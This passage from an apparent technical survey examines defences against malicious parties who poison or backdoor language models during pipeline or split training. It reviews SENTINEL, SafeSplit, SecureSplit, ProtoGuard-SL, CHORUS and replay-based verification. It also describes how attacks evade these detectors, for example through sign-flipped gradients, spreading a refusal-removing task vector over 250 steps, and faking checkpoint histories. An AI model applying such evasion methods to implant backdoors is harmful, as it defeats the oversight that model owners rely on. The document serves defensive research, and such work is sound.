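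The verifier adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate near a target. If too many recent deviations from accepted messages fall outside the limits, it multiplies k by 1.1 (for activations) and tries again. In the example, k becomes 1.65 and the limit becomes 0.66. If too few fall outside, it lowers k.

A corrupted message can also make honest holders further along look faulty. If the second stage sends nonsense, the third will process it correctly but still produce nonsense, and a simple detector would flag both. In SENTINEL, the verifier that first detects the problem alerts the later verifiers, which mark that batch as tainted. They do not count it against the later holders or use it to update their averages. On the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient in place of the real one, so training continues and the workers notice nothing unusual.

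The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is about 100 times over the limit. It removes one violation from the worker's count after 100 clean steps in a row.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

The main experiments pretrained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-style model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight replicas of each. All workers were honest for the first 1,000 steps so the verifiers could set their averages and thresholds. After that, two of the eight replicas at a stage could attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues assumed that the workers holding the first layer and the last two were honest.

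SENTINEL stopped most of the crude attacks quickly. When malicious workers sent zeros forward on C4, the final loss without verification was 11.76, compared with 3.82 in an ordinary run. With SENTINEL it was 3.81, and the verifiers banned the attackers after an average of 6.5 steps. A harder test made three of the eight replicas malicious and gave each a random attack:

| Training text | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Final loss under attack, with SENTINEL | Final loss without attack |
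|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8 | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7 | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5 | 3.784 | 3.778 |

The results were less consistent in larger runs. With a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 workers, SENTINEL detected about 69% of the malicious ones. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it detected none of the workers that added random noise. When workers in that model's runs sent activations from 100 steps earlier, only 37.5% of those it flagged were malicious. On 128 separate cloud machines using SWARM's partly random routing, it flagged no honest workers but missed a third of the malicious ones.

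SENTINEL failed most clearly on attacks that changed the signs of gradients. On C4 and FineWeb, it detected none of the workers that reversed their gradients or flipped a random 1%, 10% or 30% of the signs. On OpenWebText, it detected a few of those that flipped 1% or 10%. The equivalent attacks on activations were much easier to detect, and SENTINEL detected every worker that reversed its activations.

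The likely reason is that activations have a stable average pattern, while gradients point in different directions for different examples and average out near zero. In the toy pipeline, suppose the stored average is 0 and the middle holder sends back −3 instead of 3. Both numbers are 3 away from the average, so the change can't be detected from the distance, even though it makes the first holder move its weight in the wrong direction.

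Some attacks that escaped detection did noticeable harm, although Dolatabadi and colleagues say that such attacks do little. Flipping 1% of the signs on C4 raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.99. This means that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 46 to 54. The sign attacks also show that SENTINEL is a weak check against hijacking, because gradients for the wrong task can be of ordinary size.

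### What the convergence theorem covers

The claim that undetected attacks do little harm also rests on a theorem. It assumes that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious and that the threshold is fixed. With the constants combined, the bound has the form:

average squared gradient over T steps ≤ A/T + B·ζ² + C

The first term shrinks as training goes on, and C comes from ordinary noise in the data. ζ is the most that undetected messages can disturb the weight gradients, and it is proportional to the threshold. A small total means the model spends most of training near points where the loss is almost flat, as it should in successful training. So, according to the theorem, a tighter threshold makes attackers less able to keep the model away from these points.

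The proof has a gap. It assumes that a small change to a message can cause only a small change in the distance the verifier measures, and concludes that an undetected change must be small. But the assumption shows only that small changes can go undetected. A large change can leave the distance the same, as when the middle holder sends −3 instead of 3. The experiments with reversed gradients are a real example. The theorem is also limited to a simpler training method than the one in the experiments, which used AdamW and moving thresholds.

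Even a repaired proof would not help much with backdoors, because the bound is on the loss on the training data. In the toy pipeline, that loss is the same whether d is 0 or 100. The middle holder's messages are correct in both cases, so ζ is 0, and training can satisfy the bound with the backdoor in place.

Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain despite SENTINEL. They tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked and deliberately drifted away from its averages, and it caught all of them. But without verification those attacks roughly doubled the loss, so the result is little evidence of whether SENTINEL would catch an attacker who wants the loss to look normal.

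### When one party holds the whole stage

SENTINEL treats the majority of a stage's replicas as the standard of honest behaviour. In the four-stage finance run, which has no replicas, a single malicious outsider holds the second stage. The verifier's average for that stage therefore comes entirely from the attacker's messages.

The average also adapts quickly. If a change in the weights permanently shifts the activations, the moving average will include 93% of the shift 25 steps later, provided the verifier keeps updating it. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker waited 25 steps between additions, so the verifier would have accepted most of the shift from each addition as normal before the next one.

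A separate rule makes this worse. When more than half the workers at a stage deviate at once, SENTINEL treats this as a natural change in the data or model, updates its averages and continues. If a stage has only one holder, the rule applies to every alarm that holder causes. The pseudocode still adds a violation to the holder's count, so repeated alarms might eventually lead to a ban, but the written description treats the event as harmless.

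Replicas owned by different people would help, unless they average their weights, which would make them all send similar activations. SENTINEL does not check the averaging. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave that to existing defences for data-parallel training, and found that two of these, Krum and Bulyan, can run alongside SENTINEL.

An owner might hope that assigning workers to stages at random would keep attackers in the minority. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious workers a run can then tolerate:

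dp/2 − p√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

Here p is the number of stages, d is the number of replicas of each stage and ε is the acceptable chance of failure. For the paper's own layout of 16 stages with eight replicas each, setting ε to 5% gives a negative number, so the formula provides no guarantee. With 100 replicas of each stage, it allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600. The bound is conservative and the real odds are better, but the argument offers little reassurance unless each stage has many replicas.

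The honest warm-up also fits poorly, because SENTINEL's took 1,000 steps and the whole finance run lasted 750. In fine-tuning, the owner can instead run finance text through the public model and use those activations and gradients to set the first averages and thresholds. Dai and colleagues found that activations in the early layers hardly changed direction during fine-tuning, so this baseline might stay useful for the second stage throughout the run.

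The test would still be coarse. The verifier compares the activations for one batch with an average over many others, so its limits have to allow for ordinary differences between texts. If adding a tenth of a task vector changes the activations less than switching from text about tax to text about shares does, the verifier will not detect it. Nobody has measured how these two changes compare in the pipeline attack, and all of SENTINEL's published runs were pretraining.

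### What to log and how to read an alarm

For every message, the owner should record the step, the examples in the batch, the stage, the sending machine, the four distances and the limits at the time. The log should also include changes to the learning rate, data mix, compression and software, since these are the first causes to rule out after an alarm. Where stages have replicas, the owner should also record which replicas took part in each averaging step.

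Keeping the full messages takes more storage. Snewin's figure for a 7.5-billion-parameter model is 67 megabytes per sequence and boundary. At that size, a 750-step run with eight sequences per step and three boundaries would produce about 2.4 terabytes, counting both directions. One compromise is to keep everything for a random sample of steps and for a short period around each alarm. The owner should store these files as carefully as the training data, because Dai and colleagues showed that activations can reveal the text.

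A fixed test input would make the log more informative. The verifier could save the first stage's activations for a few texts and send them unchanged to the second holder every few steps, without training on them. Because the input stays the same, any change in the reply would come from the second holder's weights. Ordinary training should change the reply gradually. Each of Ersoy and colleagues' additions probably moved the weights further than an ordinary step, so it might show up as a jump. This is untested, and a holder that recognised the repeated input could answer it from a clean copy of its weights.

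| Alarm | What it could mean | Innocent explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica's activations are far from the average, and later stages deviate on the same batch | That replica is sending corrupted activations | Unusual text, such as code or a table; a hardware fault; a machine that rejoined with old weights | Send the same batch to another replica |
| False labels hardly change the gradients | Hijacking somewhere after this stage | The model has not learned the task; the last holder ignored the labels | Repeat the test with more false batches |
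| Most recent gradients are outliers | Hijacking, or a large change in a later stage | The reference set is too old; the learning rate changed | Rebuild the reference set from a recent checkpoint |
| A whole stage shifts at once | Malicious weights have spread through averaging, or one party controls the stage | A new kind of data; a new learning rate | Check the log for a planned change, and save the weights |
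| The reply to the fixed input jumps | Someone changed the weights directly | The holder restored an earlier checkpoint; an unusually large update | Save the weights before and after the jump |

Changes in the data may cause more false alarms in post-training than in pretraining, because owners often combine very different datasets. A run that switches from finance conversations to harmful requests paired with refusals will change the activations at every stage. Shuffling the datasets together from the start would avoid a sudden shift, but it would also widen the limits on what counts as normal.

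False alarms add up even when the rate is low. With one message per boundary and direction at each step, the finance run's three boundaries and two directions produce 4,500 messages over 750 steps. If the owner checks four distances, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they should expect up to 18 false flags, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' attacker misbehaved on only ten steps. Alarms about whole runs have the same problem. If one holder in 100 is hijacking and a detector has SplitOut's 14% false alarm rate on CIFAR-100, it will flag about 14 honest holders along with the guilty one. An owner who bans a holder at the first alarm will therefore usually ban an honest one. It makes more sense to save the weights and messages from the steps around the alarm and examine them before accusing anyone.

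## Inspecting weights and embeddings during training

An owner who has saved a stage's weights from before and after an alarm still has to tell a poisoned change from an ordinary one. Split learning researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor in how weights change during training and in the activations (called embeddings in these papers) that different examples produce. In most of this work, the inspector trains the layers it is protecting on data supplied by the suspect, whereas in a pipeline the suspect trains the layers on the owner's data.

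### SafeSplit: checking the weights after each turn

Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) designed *SafeSplit*, which they believe is the first defence against backdoors from malicious clients in U-shaped split learning. The clients take turns training, and each passes the first and last layers to the next, while the server keeps the middle layers. A malicious client trains on mislabelled images that contain a trigger, and the gradients it sends implant part of the backdoor in the server's layers.

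The server can't see the images, and it can't compare clients directly because each starts from the weights the previous one left. If the server misses one bad turn, every later client builds on a poisoned model. It therefore saves its layers after every turn, keeps as many versions as there are clients, and gives each version two scores.

For the first score, the server subtracts the previous version of the weights from each new version to get the change made during that turn. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. If four neighbouring weights all rise by 1, the slowest wave describes the change completely. If they change by 1, −1, 1 and −1, most of the change goes into the fastest wave. The server keeps only the slow waves and uses them to measure how far each version's change is from the others. With ten clients, a version's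 score is the sum of its distances to the nearest six.

Rieger and colleagues chose the slow waves because they expect new behaviour to affect those most. That reasoning is doubtful, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with their connections, doesn't affect the network's output but alters which changes count as slow. The transform doesn't reveal anything hidden either, since with the usual scaling it preserves the distances between updates. Keeping only the slow waves means comparing a fixed but fairly arbitrary part of each update. That can still work if a poisoned turn moves the weights very differently from an honest one.

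The second score, the rotational distance, is meant to capture the direction of a change and ignore its size. The server multiplies each weight by the average of its row and by the average of its column, and uses the two products as the coordinates of a point. A weight of 3 whose row and column both average 2 gives the point (6, 6), at an angle of 45 degrees. If the weight becomes 4 and the column average rises to 3, the point moves to (8, 12), at about 56 degrees, which is a rotation of about 11 degrees, or 0.03 of a full circle. The server compares these rotations across turns.

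If the multiplication works weight by weight, as the description suggests, both coordinates are multiples of the same weight, so its size cancels out and the angle depends only on the two averages and the weight's sign. Even a large change would then leave the angle unchanged if it didn't alter the averages or the sign. In the conference proceedings, Rieger and colleagues give a different formula, the angle between successive sets of weights, which was printed by accident according to the full version. A detector built from the proceedings will therefore differ from the one in the full version.

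A version passes if it is among the lowest six of ten on both scores. If the latest version fails, the server goes back to the most recent one that passes, and the next client starts from there. The server doesn't ban the client whose work it discarded.

The main experiments used ten clients, two of them malicious:

| Data | Trigger | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
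|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Striped background behind a car | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coloured rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST | White rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Coloured rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Coloured rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

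SafeSplit also stopped attackers who trained their models to keep the two scores low. But the results look almost too good. In an appendix, Rieger and colleagues report that a model with no backdoor mistakenly put 10.5% of images with the red rectangle in the attacker's target class. It is hard to see why an attacked model would do so only 0.3% of the time, unless the set-ups differed. *SecureSplit*, which describes a rival defence, reran SafeSplit with the same numbers of clients and found that attacks still succeeded 15% to 32% of the time on four data sets.

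The ranking rule also makes the server regularly discard good work, because four versions out of ten fail each score even if every client is honest. This may be why accuracy in an unattacked run was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

The most worrying result for post-training is that the gap between honest and malicious scores shrinks as the model's accuracy levels off. A pretrained language model may be close to that point from the start. SafeSplit did work in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which also began with a pretrained network, but that network had 100 new classes to learn.

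Rieger and colleagues also tried a client that trained the backdoor only into the last layers, which the server can't inspect. The attack failed even without a defence, and they concluded that an attacker has to change the server's layers. But in the ResNet-18 they used for CIFAR-10, those last layers contain only 5,130 of the network's 11.2 million weights, so the failure is weak evidence about an attacker who holds a quarter of a language model's layers.

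### SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL: filtering out marked examples

In vertical split learning, attacks such as VILLAIN mark the activations of a few training examples. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL try to find those examples and drop them before the server's layers learn from them.

SecureSplit works on a whole batch at once, which in the experiments meant 5,000 examples. It first reduces each example's activations to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. It then expands them into many dimensions again with a polynomial kernel, which combines and multiplies the numbers so that small differences become larger. The server takes the median in each dimension as the centre and finds the smallest radius R that contains half the examples. It keeps every example within this distance of the centre:

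R × (1 + 1/(1.5 + σ))

Here σ is the variance of the transformed activations. If R is 2 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 3. If σ rises to 3.5, the limit falls to 2.4, because a wide spread may be a sign of poisoning. The transformation makes a large difference. When *SecureSplit* applied the same kind of filter to the original activations, attacks still succeeded 45% to 70% of the time.

A single centre for all the data could penalise legitimate but unusual examples. ProtoGuard-SL avoids this by using the labels, which the server has in this form of split learning. It calculates the median activations for each class, called a prototype, and measures every example's cosine similarity to every prototype. A typical cat might score 0.9 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for lorry. An example labelled as a cat that scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 is at a distance of about 0.62 from that typical profile. The server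 ranks the examples in each class by this distance. By its formula, the default setting keeps roughly the most typical half, so in a class of 99 it keeps 50.

Both defences faced VILLAIN, He and colleagues' replacement attack, and BadVFL, which puts the trigger into a client's raw data. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Defence | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
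|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | SecureSplit | 76% | 6% | 84% | 85% |
| VILLAIN | ProtoGuard-SL | 92% | 6% | 80% | 83% |
| He and colleagues | SecureSplit | 72% | 7% | 83% | 83% |
| He and colleagues | ProtoGuard-SL | 95% | 5% | 77% | 85% |
| BadVFL | SecureSplit | 47% | 4% | 80% | 85% |
| BadVFL | ProtoGuard-SL | 89% | 3% | 79% | 84% |

The results on other data were similar. Across four image data sets and five attacks, SecureSplit reduced the attack success rate from 43–94% to 2–9%. ProtoGuard-SL reduced it from at least 89% to at most 8% on three data sets, one of them a table of bank marketing records.

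It is odd that accuracy usually rose, especially with ProtoGuard-SL, which throws away about half of each batch. Accuracy of around 84% on CIFAR-10 is also surprisingly high for the plain fully connected networks that both papers describe. An independent rerun would be useful, particularly since Zhao and colleagues found that VILLAIN did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 in their own set-up.

The strength of the trigger may also have helped the defence, because a stronger trigger is easier to find. The SecureSplit experiments used a trigger strength of 4, which is ten times VILLAIN's default if both papers define strength the same way. But SecureSplit also held up at strengths down to 0.5, and against an attacker who searched for the strongest trigger that would pass the filter. That attacker succeeded between 5% and 8% of the time but varied only the strength, so a pattern with a different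 shape might do better.

Both defences assume that most of the data are benign. SecureSplit needs this to hold across the batch as a whole, and the attackers in its experiments poisoned 1% of the examples by default. ProtoGuard-SL needs it to hold within every class, which is harder to guarantee. The attackers in its experiments poisoned 5% of the examples, enough to make up half of one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes if they were all placed there.

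That would explain a strange result in *ProtoGuard-SL*. Discarding about 30% of each class left attack success at 46–69%, while discarding half reduced it to 3–6%. If the poisoned examples had been a few clear outliers, discarding 30% should have been enough. An owner would not know how much to discard without knowing how much of a class the attacker had poisoned.

*HealSplit* (2025) describes a defence for split federated learning that performs noticeably worse, though still competitively, when the attacker adapts to it.

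### CHORUS: testing adapters that neighbours share

An inspector can also test a language model by prompting it. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes a defence called CHORUS that does this. In the experiments, 16 participants each had a full copy of a base model and trained an adapter on private data. After every round, each participant averaged its adapter with those of its three neighbours. One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Without a defence, its neighbours' models ended up refusing between 48% and 63% of such requests on average, even though the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example.

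In CHORUS, each recipient of an adapter loads it into the base model and runs two tests. The first test gives the model an example in which a request containing an unusual word is refused, followed by a new request containing the same word. A model with a backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than one with a clean adapter, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. A recipient flags the adapter if the model refuses more than 25% of the time, and the recipients then decide by majority vote.

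The second test checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal. The recipients prompt the adapter with helpful examples, collect phrases that keep appearing in its answers, and share them. Each recipient then measures how much more likely the adapter is to produce a phrase after seeing it in the prompt. The probability normally rises a lot, but an adapter trained on the phrase already gives it a high probability, so the increase is small.

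In one case, a phrase's log-probability per token rose by 1.07 with the recipient's own adapter and fell by 0.08 with the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. Recipients reject an adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. They ignore phrases whose log-probability barely changes even with their own adapter, since these are probably common expressions.

With Llama 2 7B on one of the data sets, each test alone caught about nine in ten of the attacker's adapters. Together, the tests caught all of them in every round of the main experiments, for both models and both data sets. They wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters and reduced attack success among the attacker's neighbours to 2.2% or less. The main drawback was that a run took three to four times as long.

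Biswas and colleagues compared this with AlignIns, which compares only the weights of each adapter with those of its neighbours. AlignIns rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. They point out that the value furthest from the median is always at least one standard deviation away from it, so a detector that rejects anything beyond that distance will reject at least one adapter in almost every round. SafeSplit's ranking rule has a similar fault.

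CHORUS depends on several parties receiving the same adapter. Each must have a whole model to run it in and its own adapter to compare it with. In the four-stage finance run, only one party holds the second stage. The other parties hold different layers, so their weights cannot serve as a reference, and none of them can answer a prompt alone.

The owner could partly make up for this by putting the second stage's weights into the public Llama model and using the unmodified model as the reference. But there would be no vote to correct a mistake, and the reference would have no finance training, so a standard disclaimer learned from honest data might look like a memorised phrase. Both tests are also designed for backdoors that add a refusal, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor removes refusals, and its harmful answers need not share any phrase.

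### Inspecting a stage that someone else trained

The four defences need quite different access:

| Defence | What the inspector reads | What else it needs | Who or what must be mostly honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSplit | Successive versions of its own layers | Nothing | The clients |
| SecureSplit | Activations for every example in a batch | Nothing | The examples in the batch |
| ProtoGuard-SL | Activations for every example in a batch | Labels | The examples in each class |
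| CHORUS | Adapters from neighbours | The base model, its own adapter and some prompts | The recipients of each adapter |

A pipeline owner can get activations from the traffic between stages, so SecureSplit's filter would be easy to run there. It might catch an intermediate holder that marked the activations of selected examples, as VILLAIN does. It would probably miss a backdoor in the holder's own weights, because the trigger never appears in the training data. Every example passes through the same altered weights, so there is no minority of poisoned activations to detect.

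SafeSplit's approach of comparing successive versions of the weights is more relevant, but the owner first has to obtain them. The owner could require the holder to send a checkpoint (a full copy of the stage's weights) at regular intervals. Four layers of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model contain about 240 million weights, or half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Over the 750-step run, checkpoints every 25 steps would take about 15 gigabytes, and checkpoints at every step about 365 gigabytes. For a 100-billion-parameter model in 16 equal stages, each checkpoint would be about 12.5 gigabytes, so sending one at every step would soon become impractical over an ordinary connection.

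A dishonest holder could train with one set of weights and send the owner another. The owner can run some logged inputs through a checkpoint and compare the results with what the holder sent at the time, but this won't expose a backdoor that does nothing on ordinary text. ZORRO, a split learning defence, addresses a similar problem by making clients prove that they ran a check correctly.

Even without such a proof, the series of checkpoints has to start at the public weights and end at the weights the owner collects. If the finished stage contains a backdoor, the change that produced it must therefore appear somewhere in the series, although the holder can choose when it appears and invent a smooth history for it.

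SafeSplit's scores would not be safe to use unchanged. They depend on a backdoor conflicting with what honest training has taught, but training on finance conversations teaches nothing that conflicts with answering harmful requests after a trigger word. They also depend on most changes between checkpoints being honest. With a checkpoint every 25 steps, each of the first ten changes in Ersoy and colleagues' attack would contain one of the attacker's additions. The first honest change, from step 250 to step 275, would then be the outlier, and the server might well return to a poisoned checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint at every step would avoid this second problem, since only one change in 25 would contain an addition.

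### What a gradual injection might look like

By the earlier estimate, each of the attacker's additions was as large as 2.2 to 50 ordinary steps, so its size alone might reveal it. All ten additions also point in exactly the same direction, which is a second weakness.

Suppose ordinary steps are all the same length and point in unrelated directions. Let L be the size of an addition, measured in ordinary steps, and n the number of steps between checkpoints. Two changes that each contain an addition will then have a cosine similarity of about L²/(n + L²), compared with near zero for two changes without one.

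| Time between checkpoints | Addition equal to 2.2 steps | Addition equal to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |
| 25 steps | 0.17 | 0.99 |

With a checkpoint at every step, the owner could compare all the changes with one another and look for a small group that are nearly parallel. Small additions could be hard to find if checkpoints are saved only every 25 steps. Honest changes also point in partly similar directions, because they all reduce the same loss and the optimiser carries some of its direction over from one step to the next, so a similarity of 0.17 might be ordinary.

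An attacker that expected this inspection could add 1/250 of the task vector at each of the first 250 steps. At the lower estimate, each addition would be 0.09 times the length of an ordinary step and would make that step about 0.4% longer, which is probably too little to notice. Because the additions all point the same way, they would still add up to 22 step lengths, whereas 250 ordinary steps in unrelated directions would end only about 16 step lengths from where they started.

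The owner should therefore also check how far the stage's weights have moved since the start of the run. The best comparison would be an honest run on the same data, if the owner has the resources for one. Comparing the stage with the trusted stages is less precise, because different layers naturally move by different amounts. An attacker could respond by penalising the size of the task vector while training its backdoor, and it isn't clear how small the vector could get before the trigger stopped working.

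### An experiment to find out

To test this, experimenters could repeat the finance run many times and save the second stage's weights after every step. Some runs should have no attack and use different random seeds, data orders, learning rates and fine-tuning data. Others should use the attack as published, the version spread over 250 steps, or a version with a penalty on the size of the vector. The experimenters could then calculate the length of each weight change, its similarity to the other changes, the total distance the weights moved, and SafeSplit's two scores. Repeating the calculations without some of the saved checkpoints would show how often an owner needs them.

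They should set the alarm thresholds on one group of honest runs and count false alarms on another. If the second group has 30 runs and none produces a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs with no false alarms, which should be feasible at 750 steps each on a 1-billion-parameter model.

Another set of runs should add a harmless task vector of the same size on the same schedule, such as one that changes the model's writing style. If the method flags these runs as often as the backdoored ones, it is detecting tampering in general. That is still useful to the owner, because an honest holder has no reason to add anything to its weights. If the spread-out attack looks the same as honest training even with a checkpoint at every step, statistics on the weights are not enough, and the owner will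 have to check the holder's calculations.

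## Checking that each stage did the computation it was given

Apart from rounding, a training step has only one correct result for a given set of weights, data and settings. The owner can therefore check a step by repeating it and comparing the results. This doesn't require knowing what a backdoor looks like in the weights, so it can catch attacks that nobody has thought of. The main difficulty is the extra computation, since the simplest version does all the work twice.

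### What to compare

To repeat one of the second stage's steps in the four-stage finance run, the owner needs the stage's weights, the activations from the first stage, the activation gradients from the third, and the optimiser's stored state. The owner then compares the resulting outgoing messages, weights and optimiser state with the holder's.

A checker needs to compare the weights as well as the messages, because a holder can compute the messages correctly from altered weights. Suppose the middle holder in the toy pipeline raises d, its weight for the rare word, from 0 to 10 during step 25. The gradient for d was 0, so d should not have changed, but only a comparison of the weights will show that it did.

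The optimiser state matters because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to calculate each update. If the owner did not check these averages, the holder could store a false one for d, and a correctly calculated update would then push d upwards. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, also saves the random number generator's state and the run's position in the data and in the learning rate schedule, because changing any of these can alter the run.

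The checks must also confirm that the first step started from the public weights and that each later step started from the state in which the previous one ended. Finally, they must confirm that the weights the owner collects match the last state, which rules out an edit after training like the one in *Dullahan*.

A stage will still pass the check if it correctly processes poisoned data or false gradients from a dishonest neighbour. The owner therefore has to check every outside stage, and needs a separate reason to trust the data.

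### Doing the work twice

Lu and colleagues designed a check that uses duplicate layers to stop sabotage. They tested their sabotage attacks by fine-tuning OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom models in pipelines spread over several types of graphics card. When the attacker flipped the signs of activations on 70% of steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had a perplexity of 843 on research abstracts, compared with 35 in a clean run. Flipping them on only 30% of steps gave a perplexity of 29, which is better than the clean run. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had turned off dropout, a standard remedy for it, to keep the duplicate layers consistent.

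The defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers in addition to its own. In the toy pipeline, the middle holder would send the last holder both the 2 it received and the 6 it calculated, and the last holder would check that 3·2 = 6. A dishonest middle holder could send 4 and claim to have received 4/3, which would pass the check. To prevent this, the first holder also sends its 2 directly to the last holder.

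An alarm does not identify the misbehaving stage, because a misbehaving stage could itself raise a false alarm. After an alarm, Lu and colleagues route the messages through a trusted server, which narrows the possibilities to two neighbouring stages. Training then continues without those two.

Lu and colleagues describe this as a 100% detection strategy. With an attack on half the steps, the defence reduced the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Bloom model on the abstracts from 818 to 28. The clean run's perplexity was 59, so overfitting probably distorts this comparison too, and it is hard to tell how close the defence comes to honest training.

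They did not test a backdoor, and whether the defence would catch one depends on how the neighbour keeps its copy in sync with the original. If it updates the copy independently, a backdoor added to the original will make the weights of the two copies differ. Their outputs may still match, as they do in the toy pipeline when the rare word is absent, so the neighbour should compare weights as well. If the neighbour instead refreshes its copy from the original, it will copy the backdoor too.

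Dolatabadi and colleagues claim that duplication halves training speed, citing 12,966 tokens per second for SENTINEL and 6,483 for full duplication. The second figure is probably an estimate, because it is exactly half the first and they call the comparison conceptual.

Duplication adds less work when only one stage is untrusted. In the finance run, duplicating the second stage would add about a quarter to the total work. But an owner with a machine that could keep up with the second stage could run that stage itself. Duplication makes more sense if the owner checks only some steps on a slower machine, or hires a second outsider.

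### Comparing replicas of a stage

If a stage already has replicas, the owner can compare their weights with little extra work by having each replica send a hash of its weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. If the replicas average their weight gradients and apply the same update, they should all have the same weights after every step. If one replica secretly raises d to 10, its hash will no longer match the others.

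A dishonest replica could keep a clean copy of the weights and send that copy's hash, so the owner also needs to hash the weights it collects at the end. The check fails if the attacker submits a false weight gradient for averaging, because every replica then applies the same poisoned update and the hashes agree. Detecting this requires recalculating the gradient from that replica's own data.

Replicas that average their weights are harder to compare. They differ before averaging even when no one has tampered with them, and averaging spreads part of the attacker's addition to all of them. The owner would have to check the work each replica has done since the last average.

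The owner also needs to know which replica to trust. A majority is weak evidence if one party has registered several machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage, mainly so that training can continue when volunteers leave. In their example, the owner runs 40 of the 320 machines. These trusted workers could also provide the reference hash and the final weights, though the weights would still contain any misbehaviour implanted through the averaged gradients.

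### Settling a disagreement

When two outsiders give different results for the same work, the owner can use refereed delegation to find out which one is wrong without repeating the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to neural networks.

For example, suppose two unconnected holders both compute the second stage in the finance run, and one carries out the ten-step attack. Each saves its weights and optimiser state every 25 steps and sends the owner a hash of them. The hashes differ at step 25, so they rerun the first 25 steps and send a hash after each step. The first 24 hashes match, which narrows the dispute to step 25.

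Both holders then list every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication or a weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The two lists should agree until the attacker adds its task vector. If the attacker lists the addition as an operation, the owner can see that it isn't in the agreed program. Otherwise, the attacker has to claim a false result for an ordinary weight update, which the owner can check by recalculating that one operation.

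Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the holders save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints, they repeat less than 1.1%, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The method guarantees the right result if at least one holder is honest. If all the holders collude and send the same false weights, no dispute arises. The method also requires at least two holders to do the full computation.

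*Verde* treats training as a single program on one graphics card and leaves pipelines to future work. To adapt it to a pipeline stage, the owner would have to give both holders of the stage the same incoming messages and keep hashes of them. Otherwise, each holder could blame a difference in their results on its inputs.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines can run the same computation correctly and get slightly different results, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into many parts and combine them in an order that depends on the chip. Hashes of the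 results then differ even though both machines did the computation they were given.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators also differ, so two machines can produce different random numbers from the same seed.

Most machine learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a machine repeat its own results exactly. Matching results across different hardware is harder. Gensyn's RepOps library does this by fixing conventions such as the order of every sum. Gensyn's engineers used it in *Verde* and later to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters.

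| Method | Where results match exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings (Xia and colleagues) | The same type of chip and software | 13% to 50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on text length |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Different Nvidia chips | For a 1-billion-parameter model, 67% more training time on an A100 and 374% more on an older T4 |
| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Nvidia and Apple graphics chips, and ordinary processors | About five times the cost of optimised training |

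The reported overheads of RepOps differ partly because Arun and colleagues compared it with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while Donaghy and colleagues compared it with faster 16-bit training. OPEN-1B was trained on 48 graphics cards in a data-parallel run, not a pipeline. In exchange for the overhead, a single consumer device can replay any step of that run and get exactly the same bits.

Checking a single stage is easier because the owner starts from the exact messages that stage received, so rounding elsewhere in the pipeline doesn't matter. If the stage's holder uses a common type of GPU, the owner can rent the same type and rerun the stage with deterministic settings.

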